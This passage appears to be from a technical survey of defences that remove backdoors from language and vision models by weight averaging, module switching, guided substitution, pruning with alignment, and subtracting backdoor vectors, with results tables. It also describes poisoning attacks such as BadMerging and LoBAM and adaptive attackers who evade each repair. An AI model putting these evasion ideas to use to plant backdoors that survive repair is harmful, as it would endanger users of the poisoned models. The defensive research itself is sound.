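A small network shows why swapping layers can remove a backdoor that averaging only weakens. Let its response to the trigger be $v_1v_2$, where the first layer detects the trigger and the second turns the detection into the attacker's label. The backdoored model has $(v_1, v_2) = (1,\ 1)$ and the clean one has $(0,\ 0)$. Their average, $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12)$, still responds with strength ¼. Taking one layer from each gives $(1,\ 0)$ or $(0,\ 1)$, and neither responds to the trigger. The clean task should survive the swap because both models learned it starting from the same pre-trained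 weights, so modules in the same position have similar functions.

The researchers support the idea with a theorem about the two-layer linear network that they used to analyse averaging, ignoring the small product of the two weight changes. The superscripts $i$ and $j$ mark the changes in each of the two models. For an input $x$, the models then differ by two vectors, one from each layer:

$$a = W_2(\Delta W_1^j - \Delta W_1^i)x, \qquad b = (\Delta W_2^j - \Delta W_2^i)W_1x .$$

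The output of the averaged model lies at a distance of $\tfrac12\|a+b\|$ from each source, so the two distances add up to $\|a+b\|$. A switched model lies $\|a\|$ from one source and $\|b\|$ from the other. The theorem is the triangle inequality,

$$\|a+b\| \le \|a\| + \|b\| ,$$

and it means that switching moves the output at least as far from the two backdoored models, in total, as averaging does.

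The inequality holds for every input, including clean ones, so it does not show that switching harms the backdoor more than the clean task. Its two sides are equal when both layers push the output in the same direction, as they might if both had learned to favour the attacker's label. The theorem also leaves out the product of changes, which is the whole backdoor in the small example above. The case for switching therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

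For a real transformer, the defender needs a pattern that says which model supplies each module. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and so 144 positions to fill. Li and colleagues score a pattern by rules that need no data:

- It loses points when modules that pass signals to each other come from the same model. The rules cover neighbours within a layer, in consecutive layers, and across the skip connections that carry a signal past a block.
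- It loses points for drawing too heavily on one model.
- It gains points when the layers use different combinations.

An evolutionary search looks for a high-scoring pattern by starting with random patterns, slightly changing the better ones, and keeping the highest-scoring, over two million generations. The search took 2.6 hours for two models on one desktop processor. A pattern depends only on the architecture, and the one found for RoBERTa-large also worked on BERT-large and DeBERTa-large. Combining the weights then takes 16 seconds, while averaging them takes 10.

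Each pattern yields two candidates, since either model can play either part. To choose between them, the defender first looks for the attacker's target class:

1. For each class, adjust a random input until a model assigns it to that class, and record the model's internal features for it.
2. Compare these features with those of clean examples from other classes. The class with the largest difference, summed over the source models and their average, is the suspect.
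3. Keep the candidate whose features for clean examples are least like the suspect features.

This takes less than a minute. The table compares the method with plain averaging. Where both models had backdoors, each cell gives the ASR of the first trigger, then the second.

| Models combined | Averaging | Module switching | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, clean model | 39.3% | 12.2% | 4.1% |
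| Rare words, inserted sentence | 56.3%, 7.4% | 36.9%, 7.1% | 4.1%, 2.2% |
| Rare words, sentence structure | 63.9%, 29.0% | 40.5%, 27.7% | 4.1%, 16.5% |
| Rare words, synonyms | 74.0%, 50.3% | 41.7%, 39.0% | 4.1%, 12.8% |
| Image patch, physical object | 39.6%, 39.5% | 18.5%, 18.4% | 10.1%, 10.1% |

The first four rows are film-review classifiers built on RoBERTa-large, and the last is a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Switching was never worse than averaging here, and its clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of averaging's. But when both text models had backdoors, the rare-word trigger still worked 37% to 42% of the time, about ten times as often as on a clean model, so two untrusted models are too few for this method to repair a text classifier reliably. With three backdoored models, the average ASR fell below 20%.

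Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the pattern and retrains, on poisoned data, only the modules that the defender will keep. They propose using a different pattern in that case. Searches from different random starts gave three patterns that agreed in only 10 of the 144 positions, and on film reviews the other patterns still worked against an attacker who had prepared for the first. They plan to publish their patterns. Using a published pattern saves the defender 2.6 hours but lets an attacker know which modules to poison. An attacker could also train against many patterns at once, which would be a stronger test than the one they ran.

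Models that are harmless alone but backdoored when combined, as in *From Purity to Peril*, could be especially dangerous for this method. In the small network, the models $(2,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 2)$, whose average responds with strength 1, give switched candidates with strengths 4 and 0, so the method avoids the backdoor only if it chooses the second candidate. The tests of colluding models cover only models that share a backdoor.

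### Guided module substitution

Tong and colleagues consider a defender who trained a model on data from an untrusted source and discovered the backdoor after deployment. The defender still has the training set, or a small part of it, but cannot tell which examples are poisoned. Tong and colleagues' method tests which modules the backdoor needs, whereas module switching fixes its pattern in advance.

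Testing requires estimating the backdoor's strength without having the trigger. Tong and colleagues make two small sets from the training data. One is a random sample, which they treat as clean although 20% of it was poisoned in their main tests. The other contains the examples on which the infected model is most confident, since poisoned examples tend to produce unusually confident answers. Poisoned examples have the attacker's labels, so a model that no longer gives those labels on this second set has probably lost the backdoor.

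Each candidate model gets a score that rises as it stops reproducing the labels of the suspect set and falls as it loses accuracy on the random sample. A setting, 0.4 by default, controls how much accuracy counts. The search then works backwards from a complete replacement:

1. Replace all the modules of the infected model with the donor's.
2. Try restoring each module type in turn, such as every query matrix still replaced, and each layer in turn. Score every result.
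3. Keep the restoration with the highest score and repeat.
4. Stop when further steps bring no improvement, and return the best model found.

BERT-base has 12 layers of six modules each, which allows $2^{72}$ combinations of modules. The search involves no training and needs at most 171 trials, because it restores whole rows or columns of the grid of layers and module types.

The table shows results for RoBERTa-large with one donor trained on a different dataset. The donor for SST-2, a set of film reviews, was trained on IMDB reviews, and the donor for AG News was trained on BBC articles. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

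| Trigger | SST-2, averaging | SST-2, guided | AG News, averaging | AG News, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 94.8% / 84.4% | 91.6% / 4.5% | 94.1% / 92.7% | 91.0% / 2.5% |
| Inserted sentence | 95.2% / 60.1% | 92.5% / 1.9% | 94.4% / 97.8% | 92.6% / 2.4% |
| Synonyms | 94.8% / 58.8% | 91.7% / 9.7% | 93.9% / 78.0% | 91.7% / 3.2% |
| Sentence structure | 92.5% / 56.2% | 91.2% / 10.4% | 94.3% / 90.9% | 90.4% / 6.5% |

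The gain is largest where other defences worked poorly. The synonym attack, learnable word substitution, leaves no odd word to detect. A filter that removes suspicious training examples before retraining still left its ASR at 97.3% on SST-2, while guided substitution brought it below the 12.8% of a clean model.

The repaired models lost about four points of clean accuracy on SST-2. The IMDB donor alone already had 89.1% accuracy and ASRs between 4% and 14%, so the search gained only two or three points over switching to the donor. The AG News results are much better evidence. The BBC donor alone had 70.2% accuracy there and the repaired models had at least 90.4%, so the search must have kept much of what the infected model had learned while removing the backdoor.

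Results on the three 7-billion-weight models were similar. For the synonym attack on SST-2, ASR fell from over 98% to 12.2% for Llama-2, 3.8% for Mistral and 16.4% for Qwen-2.5, each close to or below the rate of a clean model. Llama-2 and Mistral lost between 3.6 and 5.6 points of clean accuracy across the four attacks.

The method is less sensitive than averaging to the choice of donor. With IMDB, Yelp and Amazon donors, ASR for the rare-word attack stayed between 3.8% and 5.4%, while ASR for the synonym attack varied more, from 12.6% to 23.2%. An untrusted donor can also work. Tong and colleagues repaired a model that had a rare-word backdoor with a donor that had a sentence-structure backdoor, and ASR fell to 4.5% with 95.4% clean accuracy. That ASR appears to be for the first model's trigger, so it does not show whether the donor's backdoor transferred with its modules.

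When the donor had the same trigger as the infected model, the replacement modules carried the same backdoor and ASR stayed at 100%. However, Li and colleagues report substantially lower ASR with switching than with averaging in this situation, so breaking up the sequence of modules may matter even when every module comes from an infected model.

The method can work even when the two sets of examples are quite impure. On SST-2, Tong and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the "clean" sample to 90%, and ASR was only 5.2%. But clean accuracy was 89.1% at every share from 60% upwards, the same as the IMDB donor's, which suggests that the search had replaced the whole model. On AG News the method failed once the share reached 80%, with an ASR of 99.75%. A defender is unlikely to have a sample that bad. With perfectly separated sets, the repaired SST-2 model had the same accuracy as a clean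 one (95.6%) and an ASR of 4.3%, so better detection of poisoned examples would mainly preserve clean accuracy.

The main experiments use ordinary poisoning attacks. An attacker who expected this repair might try to keep the model's confidence on poisoned examples no higher than on others, which would weaken the signal that guides the search.

### A second model made by pruning

Some defenders have neither a donor model nor any data. In *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the second model from the infected one. They call the method data-free because it uses no real examples, clean or poisoned, although it runs the network on random noise.

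They first look for the neurons that carry the backdoor. For 20 steps they feed an image classifier random noise with random labels and train it in reverse, raising its loss. They then measure how much each neuron's incoming weights changed:

$$\text{change}_j = \|\theta_{\text{unlearned},\,j} - \theta_{\text{backdoored},\,j}\|_1 .$$

In their measurements, the neurons that changed most on noise tended to be those that changed most when the network unlearned real poisoned images. Removing the highest-ranking neurons from the original network almost eliminates the backdoor but also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, which the defender has no data to restore.

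The second stage recovers accuracy by averaging the pruned network with the backdoored one, $\theta^* = \lambda\theta_{\text{pruned}} + (1-\lambda)\theta_{\text{backdoored}}$. Plain averaging achieves little because it only scales down the suspect neurons. The neurons that survived pruning are identical in both networks, so averaging leaves them unchanged. The removed neurons count as zero in the pruned network, so they return with their old weights scaled by $1-\lambda$.

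Lin and colleagues first align the pruned network with the backdoored one, layer by layer. The usual reason for alignment is that two networks have their neurons in different orders, but here the order is already the same. The purpose is to fill the gaps left by pruning with copies of clean neurons. They use optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost:

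1. Give each surviving neuron an equal amount to send.
2. Let each position in the backdoored layer receive an amount in proportion to its change on random noise, so that suspect positions receive most.
3. Set the cost of sending from one neuron to another as the distance between their weights, and find the cheapest plan.
4. Build the aligned layer by mixing the surviving neurons as the plan dictates, then average it with the backdoored layer.

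The table compares the three versions on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and ASR second.

| Trigger | Pruned only | Plain average | Aligned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blended image | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| Smooth, low-frequency pattern | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| Pattern specific to each image | 40.6% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |

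Alignment kept most of the accuracy that averaging restored and removed almost all of the backdoor. The reason is less certain, because averaging leaves the suspect neurons with a share $1-\lambda$ of their original weights with or without alignment. The researchers' explanation is that the clean function sent to those positions dilutes what remains of the backdoor. This fits another of their tests, in which alignment worked consistently only when the suspect positions received the most clean function, rather than an equal or random amount.

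In all 16 tested combinations of seven attacks and three image datasets, the method brought ASR below 20% and reduced accuracy by less than 10 points. Wu and Wang's neuron pruning, which used 5% of the clean training data, met both limits in ten combinations, and the only other data-free method did so in two. The limits are lenient, and the average accuracy loss was three points.

A defender with no data also cannot check accuracy after the repair, so the settings have to be right in advance. For the corner patch on CIFAR-10, values of $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.8 worked, as did removing 5% to 25% of the neurons. These wide ranges are reassuring, but they come from one attack on one small network. The paper has no experiments on language models or against attackers who prepare for the method.

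### A second model trained on a little clean data

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) considers a user who pays an outside company to fine-tune a language model. The company may return a model with a backdoor, but the user still has the original base model and the training data. The repair changes both the model's weights and the prompt.

For the first part, the user trains a LoRA adapter on the base model with 10% of the clean data, folds it into the weights, and merges the result with the model that the company returned. The merge uses spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two points instead of a straight line:

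$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}} + \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta_{\text{clean}} ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two sets of weights and $t$ sets the clean model's share. Models fine-tuned from one base should point in nearly the same direction, and then the formula is almost plain averaging. At an angle of 10 degrees and $t = \tfrac12$, each model gets a coefficient of 0.502. In the researchers' comparison on Llama-2, straight-line and spherical merging had the same overall score.

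The second part changes only the prompt, not the weights. A program picks out the important words in the user's input, looks them up in the dictionary WordNet, and adds the definitions to the prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The researchers measured each part separately. The first four rows of the table are for classifiers whose backdoor needs several trigger words to appear together. The last two are for models that give harmful answers when triggered by a scenario spread over several turns of a chat.

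| Model and task | No repair | Merge only | Definitions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, emotions | 74.9% | 4.7% | 61.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, emotions | 100% | 12.9% | 98.2% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, emotions | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 100% | 8.9% | 94.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 38% | 9% | 36% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, chat | 75% | 17% | 65% | 16% |

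The merge accounts for nearly all of the repair. Definitions alone barely affect the backdoor, and adding them after the merge usually improves the result by only a point or two. The exception is Llama-2 on emotions, where they cut the remaining ASR from 12.9% to 3.1%, perhaps because definitions can more easily distract the model from a weakened backdoor. The definitions can also be wrong. In one failed case, the program gave the ordinary verb "get" its sporting definition, the return of a difficult shot.

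The repair also worked on Llama-2-13B, where ASR fell from 100% to 5.2% and accuracy from 93.4% to 92.2%. Preparing the repair for Llama-2-7B took 19 to 34 minutes, compared with 153 to 227 minutes for full fine-tuning. A user who has no trustworthy data can generate some with a language model. With 1,600 examples generated by GPT-5, ASR was 6.7% and accuracy 86.2%, compared with 3.1% and 92.9% with trustworthy data.

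These rates are much lower than those of other single-donor averages for text classifiers, and the kind of attack may be one reason. Three of the five attacks on classifiers edit a few of the model's weights directly, and such small changes may be easier to dilute than those left by long training on poisoned data. The paper does not compare the method with averaging several donors.

The user may not need to merge at all, since the small clean model has no planted backdoor. The paper does not report that model's accuracy on its own. On film reviews, the clean accuracy of one edited GPT2-XL model rose from 57.9% to 63.0% after the repair, which is still little better than guessing between two classes. A clean model trained for the task would probably have done much better without the merge. Merging makes sense only if the company's model has learned something from the full training set that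 the user's 10% of the data cannot supply.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who expect the repair. One trained a clean model and subtracted it from the backdoored one beforehand to cancel the effect of the merge. This raised the ASR after repair on Llama-2 from 3.1% to 15.3% in the paper's table, although its text gives 8.59%. Another hid the trigger in the dictionary definitions and reached 13.5%. Neither attacker tried making the backdoor's weight change larger, as Merge Hijacking does. That would be an obvious move here, because the company controls all of training and knows that its model will have a large share of any two-model merge.

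## 2025 to 2026: estimating a backdoor's direction in weight space and subtracting it

Averaging models or swapping their modules doesn't show which part of the weight change carries the backdoor. If that part had its own direction in weight space, a defender could estimate the direction and subtract it, much as subtracting the task vector for toxic text makes a language model less toxic. In October 2025, two groups tested this idea on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Using examples of the trigger, one group cut attack success rates (ASRs) from 91% or more to 2% or less. Repairs without such examples were less reliable, and a later test found that one of them lowered clean accuracy by 21 points.

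### Training further on the trigger, then reversing

Abdelraheem and colleagues call their method TBAR, short for trigger removal by backdoor arithmetic. In its basic form, the defender knows the trigger and has the infected model, with weights $\theta_b$. The defender then does the following:

1. Collect a small set of triggered images with the attacker's label (2,000 in the main experiments).
2. Fine-tune the infected model on these images alone, which strengthens the backdoor, and call the result $\theta_{b+t}$.
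3. Take the difference as an estimate of the backdoor direction:

$$\hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b .$$

4. Subtract a scaled copy of it from the infected model:

$$\hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat\tau_t .$$

5. Try several values of $\alpha$ on a validation set and keep the best.

The defender strengthens the backdoor in order to remove it, which avoids the need for a clean version of the model. The method assumes that strengthening the backdoor changes the weights in the same direction as planting it did, so a step in the opposite direction undoes both changes.

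For subtraction to preserve the model, further training on the trigger must also mostly move weights that clean images do not depend on. The three-weight network does not meet this condition. Its output is $w_1w_2x + bs$, its backdoored weights $(w_1, w_2, b)$ are $(1,\ 1,\ 1)$, and it gives the attacker's label when the output exceeds 1.3. On a triggered input, the output rises equally fast with each weight, so a small training step moves all three, say to $(1.1,\ 1.1,\ 1.1)$. The estimated direction is then $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$, and subtracting three times this leaves $(0.7,\ 0.7,\ 0.7)$. The triggered output drops to 1.19, below the threshold, so the backdoor no longer works, but the clean output also falls from 1 to 0.49.

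### Weight disentanglement

Abdelraheem and colleagues state this condition as a hypothesis about weight disentanglement, the property that adding one task vector changes a model's behaviour only on that task's own inputs. They credit the idea to earlier work by Ortiz-Jimenez and others. Let $\tau_c$ be the clean task vector and $\tau_t$ the vector of the backdoor. The hypothesis is that, for common backdoor attacks on large pre-trained image models,

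$$f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c + \alpha_t\tau_t) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean},\\ f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ has the trigger}. \end{cases}$$

On clean images the model behaves as if nobody had added the backdoor vector, and on triggered images as if nobody had added the clean one. The disentanglement error measures how far a real model departs from this. For a classifier, it is the share of clean images on which the first two models disagree, plus the share of triggered images on which the model with both vectors disagrees with the one that has only the backdoor vector:

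$$\xi(\alpha_c,\alpha_t) = \Pr_{\text{clean}}\big[f_{c+t} \ne f_c\big] + \Pr_{\text{triggered}}\big[f_{c+t} \ne f_t\big].$$

The error runs from 0 to 2. To compute it, the researchers scaled the estimated backdoor direction until subtracting it brought ASR to zero, and defined the clean vector as the rest of the total weight change. They plotted the error over a range of scales for both vectors and found a large region where it was low.

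Part of this result follows from the set-up. When both scales are small, all the models are close to the pre-trained one and must agree. At full strength, the clean half of the error compares the repaired model with the infected one on clean images, and the researchers already knew that the repair had kept most of the accuracy. The triggered half is the real test because it measures whether adding the estimated direction to the clean pre-trained model installs the backdoor. Low error on that half is good evidence that the direction alone carries the backdoor.

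### Results on CLIP with a known trigger

The researchers poisoned 3% of the training images and fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on SUN397 (photographs of scenes), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The three triggers were a square of random noise at a random position, faint noise over the whole picture, and a slight warping of the picture. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, averaged over four runs.

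| Dataset | Trigger | Infected | Repaired | Clean accuracy before any fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | Patch | 74.4% / 91.4% | 70.7% / 1.25% | 61.5% |
| | Blended noise | 74.7% / 99.9% | 73.4% / 0.0% | 61.5% |
| | Warping | 74.7% / 99.6% | 73.3% / 0.0% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 88.8% / 99.96% | 85.6% / 0.02% | 62.5% |
| | Blended noise | 88.7% / 99.98% | 85.2% / 0.2% | 62.5% |
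| | Warping | 88.7% / 99.7% | 87.6% / 0.04% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | Patch | 67.2% / 93.6% | 63.9% / 2.0% | 59.6% |
| | Blended noise | 67.5% / 99.9% | 66.1% / 0.0% | 59.6% |
| | Warping | 67.6% / 99.9% | 65.8% / 0.0% | 59.6% |

Abdelraheem and colleagues report that the repair keeps about 96% of clean accuracy. A stricter measure counts only the accuracy that fine-tuning added, since the user could have kept the pre-trained model. For the patch trigger, the repaired model kept 88% of that gain on CIFAR-100, 71% on SUN397 and 56% on ImageNet. For the other two triggers, it kept between 77% and 96%. Subtracting the patch backdoor therefore loses the most of this gain, although a small square seems the easiest trigger to isolate.

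A convolutional CLIP model and a transformer trained without text gave similar results, with an ASR of 5.1% or less after repair. The convolutional model's worst case was again the patch on SUN397, where clean accuracy fell from 77.0% to 67.5%.

TBAR also removed BadMerging, the attack designed to survive model merging. On a model merged with TIES, ASR fell from 99.9% to 0.05% and clean accuracy from 75.0% to 74.5%. Subtraction worked even though BadMerging leaves only a small trace in the weights, which the team had thought might let it escape. However, the defender had examples of the trigger, which a user who merges strangers' models normally lacks.

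A defender with triggered examples could instead use gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on them. On CLIP this worked almost as well as TBAR for one or two passes over the examples, but more passes often sharply reduced clean accuracy. The loss can rise without limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. TBAR trains towards a low loss, which levels off, and the defender then chooses how far to move the weights in the opposite direction.

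### Using one model's vector on another

If the estimated direction describes the response to a trigger and little else, subtracting it should also remove the backdoor from other models that learned the same trigger. The team took vectors from the infected ImageNet models and subtracted them from the CIFAR-100 and SUN397 models, which shared that trigger. The CIFAR-100 models also had the same target label as the ImageNet models ("orange"), while the target for the SUN397 models was "river".

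| Trigger | CIFAR-100, own vector | CIFAR-100, ImageNet vector | SUN397, own vector | SUN397, ImageNet vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 85.6% / 0.02% | 84.6% / 0.02% | 70.7% / 1.25% | 69.3% / 1.0% |
| Blended noise | 85.2% / 0.2% | 84.5% / 0.5% | 73.4% / 0.0% | 62.9% / 5.1% |
| Warping | 87.6% / 0.04% | 87.4% / 0.5% | 73.3% / 0.0% | 73.8% / 1.7% |

Five of the six transfers caused almost no extra loss of clean accuracy. A vector learned from a backdoor that maps the trigger to "orange" also removed one that maps it to "river", so the vector seems to capture the model's sensitivity to the trigger more than the particular label. The exception is blended noise on SUN397, where the borrowed vector reduced clean accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%, almost the level of the model before fine-tuning. All of these models started from the same CLIP weights, and a direction found in one would not be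 meaningful in another without that shared starting point. The finding would help a defender who has analysed one infected model and suspects that the same attacker published others.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Most defenders have no triggered examples, so the researchers combined TBAR with DECREE, an existing method that searches for a small patch that makes the model produce nearly the same features for any picture it is pasted on. They pasted the reconstructed patch on clean images, noted which class the infected model then chose, and paired the images with captions for that class. They used these pairs in place of the true triggered examples.

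In a larger set-up, the team infected whole CLIP models, including the text encoder, by training them on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which had a trigger and a caption about bananas. They compared TBAR with CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then ASR.

| Model and trigger | Infected | CleanCLIP | TBAR, true trigger | TBAR, reconstructed trigger | Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger |
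|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, patch | 61.7% / 84.5% | 51.4% / 4.1% | 59.3% / 0.4% | 60.3% / 0.3% | 60.4% / 8.3% |
| Smaller CLIP, blended | 61.4% / 99.7% | 51.0% / 0.05% | 60.5% / 0.1% | 55.6% / 0.9% | 56.9% / 76.4% |
| Smaller CLIP, warping | 61.3% / 93.1% | 51.1% / 0.04% | 60.1% / 0.05% | 56.9% / 0.6% | 60.2% / 35.7% |
| Larger CLIP, patch | 74.9% / 99.9% | 69.0% / 1.4% | 74.2% / 0.1% | 74.3% / 15.3% | 74.4% / 49.3% |
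| Larger CLIP, blended | 74.8% / 99.9% | 69.3% / 0.3% | 74.3% / 0.2% | 73.7% / 1.2% | 74.8% / 99.9% |
| Larger CLIP, warping | 74.8% / 99.8% | 70.6% / 0.07% | 74.1% / 0.2% | 74.4% / 0.0% | 74.1% / 0.0% |

Clean fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on tasks other than ImageNet. When used to repair the patch backdoor, CleanCLIP lowered the smaller model's CIFAR-100 accuracy from 63.8% to 48.4%, while TBAR with the true trigger left it unchanged.

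With a reconstructed trigger, the defender needs a rule for choosing $\alpha$. The researchers noticed that the true ASR kept falling after the reconstructed trigger had stopped working, so they raised $\alpha$ until the reconstructed trigger failed and then continued, typically for ten more steps, unless clean accuracy fell below a limit. The limit was 90% of the starting accuracy for the smaller model and 98% for the larger one. For blended noise on the smaller model, the search ended at 90.5% of the starting accuracy, close to the limit, so the defender's choice of limit largely determined the loss. The stricter limit on the larger model may be one reason the patch kept an ASR of 15.3% there.

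Reconstruction fails in some cases. DECREE does not detect BadCLIP, a patch optimised to attack CLIP, so TBAR has no reconstructed trigger to use. With a trigger of faint stripes, the reconstructed patch made the infected model answer "television", but it had the same effect on the clean pre-trained model, so it was exploiting an existing weakness in CLIP. To find the real target, the researchers compared the scores that the two models gave each class, and "banana" had shifted most. Repair using this target cut the ASR from 99.0% to 5.4% but lowered accuracy by six points. This method also requires the clean pre-trained model, which a defender has only if the attacker started from a public one.

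### A backdoor vector from a clean twin

*Backdoor Vectors* defines the backdoor direction more directly. Fine-tune one model on a task with poisoned data and another on the same task with clean data, and subtract:

$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}} .$$

Adding a scaled copy of this vector to the clean model raises ASR steeply and leaves clean accuracy stable. The vector is useful for studying attacks, and the researchers used it to measure backdoor transfer, their term for the effect of one backdoor's vector on another's ASR. It is not useful for repair, because computing it requires the clean twin, which a defender could simply use instead.

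Backdoor vectors often transferred between attacks. Adding the vector of a second BadMerging attack raised the success of the first, and the effect was strong even when the two patches came from different random starts or sat in different corners. Transfer was weaker between attacks with different target classes or tasks. The vector of an ordinary fixed patch strengthened BadMerging's backdoor, but not the reverse.

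The researchers attribute this to similarity between the vectors. The vectors of BadMerging attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for ordinary task vectors from a single task and 0.39 to 0.47 for the vectors of fixed patches. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two vectors measured against the same clean model both contain that model's own random variation. If the three models differed from each other only at random, this shared variation alone would give a similarity of 0.5.

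Merging several backdoor vectors produced a stronger attack. When the researchers merged one infected model with nine clean ones for the same task, BadMerging's attack success rate on CIFAR-100 was 27.3%. Combining five backdoor vectors beforehand raised it to 97.2%. On 100 ImageNet classes, the rate rose from 84.0% to almost 100%.

### Subtracting the vector of a white square

*Backdoor Vectors* uses transfer between backdoors as a defence. The defender plants their own simple backdoor, triggered by a white square, computes its vector, and subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of it during the merge. If an unknown attack resembles the white-square backdoor closely enough, its success rate should fall too. The paper calls this "an assumption-free defense" because the defender need not know the attacker's data, trigger or target class.

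The table gives ASR in ten-model merges with BadMerging, for a defence with $\lambda = 0.5$, the strongest setting that the researchers report.

| Vectors the attacker combined | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, defended | ImageNet classes, no defence | ImageNet classes, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27.3% | 11.1% | 84.0% | 50.7% |
| Two | 55.1% | 26.2% | 98.2% | 84.5% |
| Three | 79.7% | 47.1% | 99.7% | 96.4% |

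Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in each case, but the defence left a working backdoor in nearly every cell and was least effective where the attack was strongest. Lower settings were less effective still. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the white square's vector did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered the CIFAR-100 figure only from 27.3% to 25.6%.

The method does rest on assumptions, contrary to the claim that it needs none. The defender needs the base model, a labelled dataset and two training runs, which are modest requirements. The larger assumption is that an unknown backdoor shifts the weights in roughly the same direction as a backdoor triggered by a white square, and the same paper reports that transfer weakens when the target class or task differs. The defender also has to pick $\lambda$ without seeing the ASR. Even a perfect estimate of the attacker's weight change would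 not be enough against BadMerging, since its trigger already works on the pre-trained model. The paper's appendix is more cautious than its abstract and describes the method as a simple baseline for further study.

### Optimising the features instead of editing the weights

*From Parameters to Feature Space*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested the white-square defence on a merge of models for six different tasks, where it did much worse than in earlier tests. BadMerging's ASR fell from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 63.6% to 42.9%, and accuracy on satellite images dropped from 62.2% to 22.5%. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of separating the weights that carry the backdoor from those that the clean tasks need. The paper promotes a rival method, but unfavourable settings alone can't explain why the defence lost 21 points of clean accuracy here and less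 than one in the earlier tests. All ten models in those tests did the same task, so the clean models could make up for any damage, whereas each skill in the six-task merge came from only one model.

Their alternative, linear feature path minimisation, adds a protective model to the merge instead of subtracting a harmful direction. It relies on a regularity called cross-task linearity. If two models come from the same pre-trained weights, averaging their weights gives nearly the same features as averaging their features:

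$$f(\alpha\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\theta_j) \approx \alpha f(\theta_i) + (1-\alpha) f(\theta_j).$$

The paper proves that the error in this approximation is at most

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ bounds the curvature of $f$ along the line between the models. The two-weight network reaches this limit exactly. The settings $(2,\ 0.5)$ and $(0.5,\ 2)$ both output 1, but their average outputs 1.5625, an error of 0.5625. The curvature is 1 and the squared distance is 4.5, so the bound at the halfway point is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 \times 4.5$, also 0.5625. The approximation is good when the models are close together, the landscape between them is flat, or the mixture stays near one end.

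The defender has the merged model, the pre-trained model and 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, and proceeds as follows:

1. Split the merged model's features into two perpendicular parts, so that one part is enough to classify clean pictures and the other is of no use for this.
2. Learn a prompt, a pattern to combine with every picture. It should shift the second part of the features strongly and in the same way for every picture, as a trigger does, while leaving the first part alone.
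3. Train a copy of the pre-trained model to classify pictures correctly with and without the prompt.
4. Run prompted pictures through both this copy and the merged model, mix the two sets of features, and train the copy until the mixture gives the right label. Meanwhile, keep adjusting the prompt to make this as hard as possible.
5. Average the weights of the copy and the merged model.

Cross-task linearity justifies the fourth step because it lets the defender mix the two models' features instead of their weights. The defender can therefore train for every point on the line between the models without building the ones in between. Like the curve repair of 2020, the method trains for low loss along a whole path, but the path is straight, training moves one of its ends, and the training images include a substitute for the trigger.

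The table shows average clean accuracy over the six tasks, then ASR on the attacked task, car model recognition. In the last column, the attacker knows the defence and makes the features of triggered pictures resemble those of real pictures of the target class.

| Defence | BadMerging | LoBAM | BadMerging, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% / 98.4% | 58.4% / 86.1% | 62.7% / 99.96% |
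| Subtracting a simple backdoor vector | 42.9% / 64.2% | 38.8% / 8.6% | 44.0% / 80.1% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 40.6% / 10.0% | 53.7% / 3.2% | 41.1% / 32.3% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 46.7% / 4.4% | 52.2% / 3.1% | 49.1% / 18.1% |
| Linear feature path minimisation | 58.7% / 0.5% | 54.5% / 3.8% | 57.1% / 2.4% |

Against BadMerging, the new method had the lowest ASR and by far the highest accuracy of the defended models. Against LoBAM, the attack that amplifies a LoRA fine-tune, its only advantage over the two sharpness-based methods was slightly higher accuracy. These results are averages, and the loss of accuracy varied by task. With BadMerging, accuracy did not change on CIFAR-100 but fell by 16.5 points on satellite images and 10 on traffic signs. ImageNet photographs do not closely resemble either, which may be why the repair preserved accuracy least on those tasks.

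The trigger also disturbed tasks that the attacker had not aimed at. Pasted on pictures from the other five tasks, it changed 69.6% of the merged model's answers, and 11.7% after the repair. (The paper prints 9.85% for the repaired model, but that average includes the attacked task, which the averages for the other defences leave out.)

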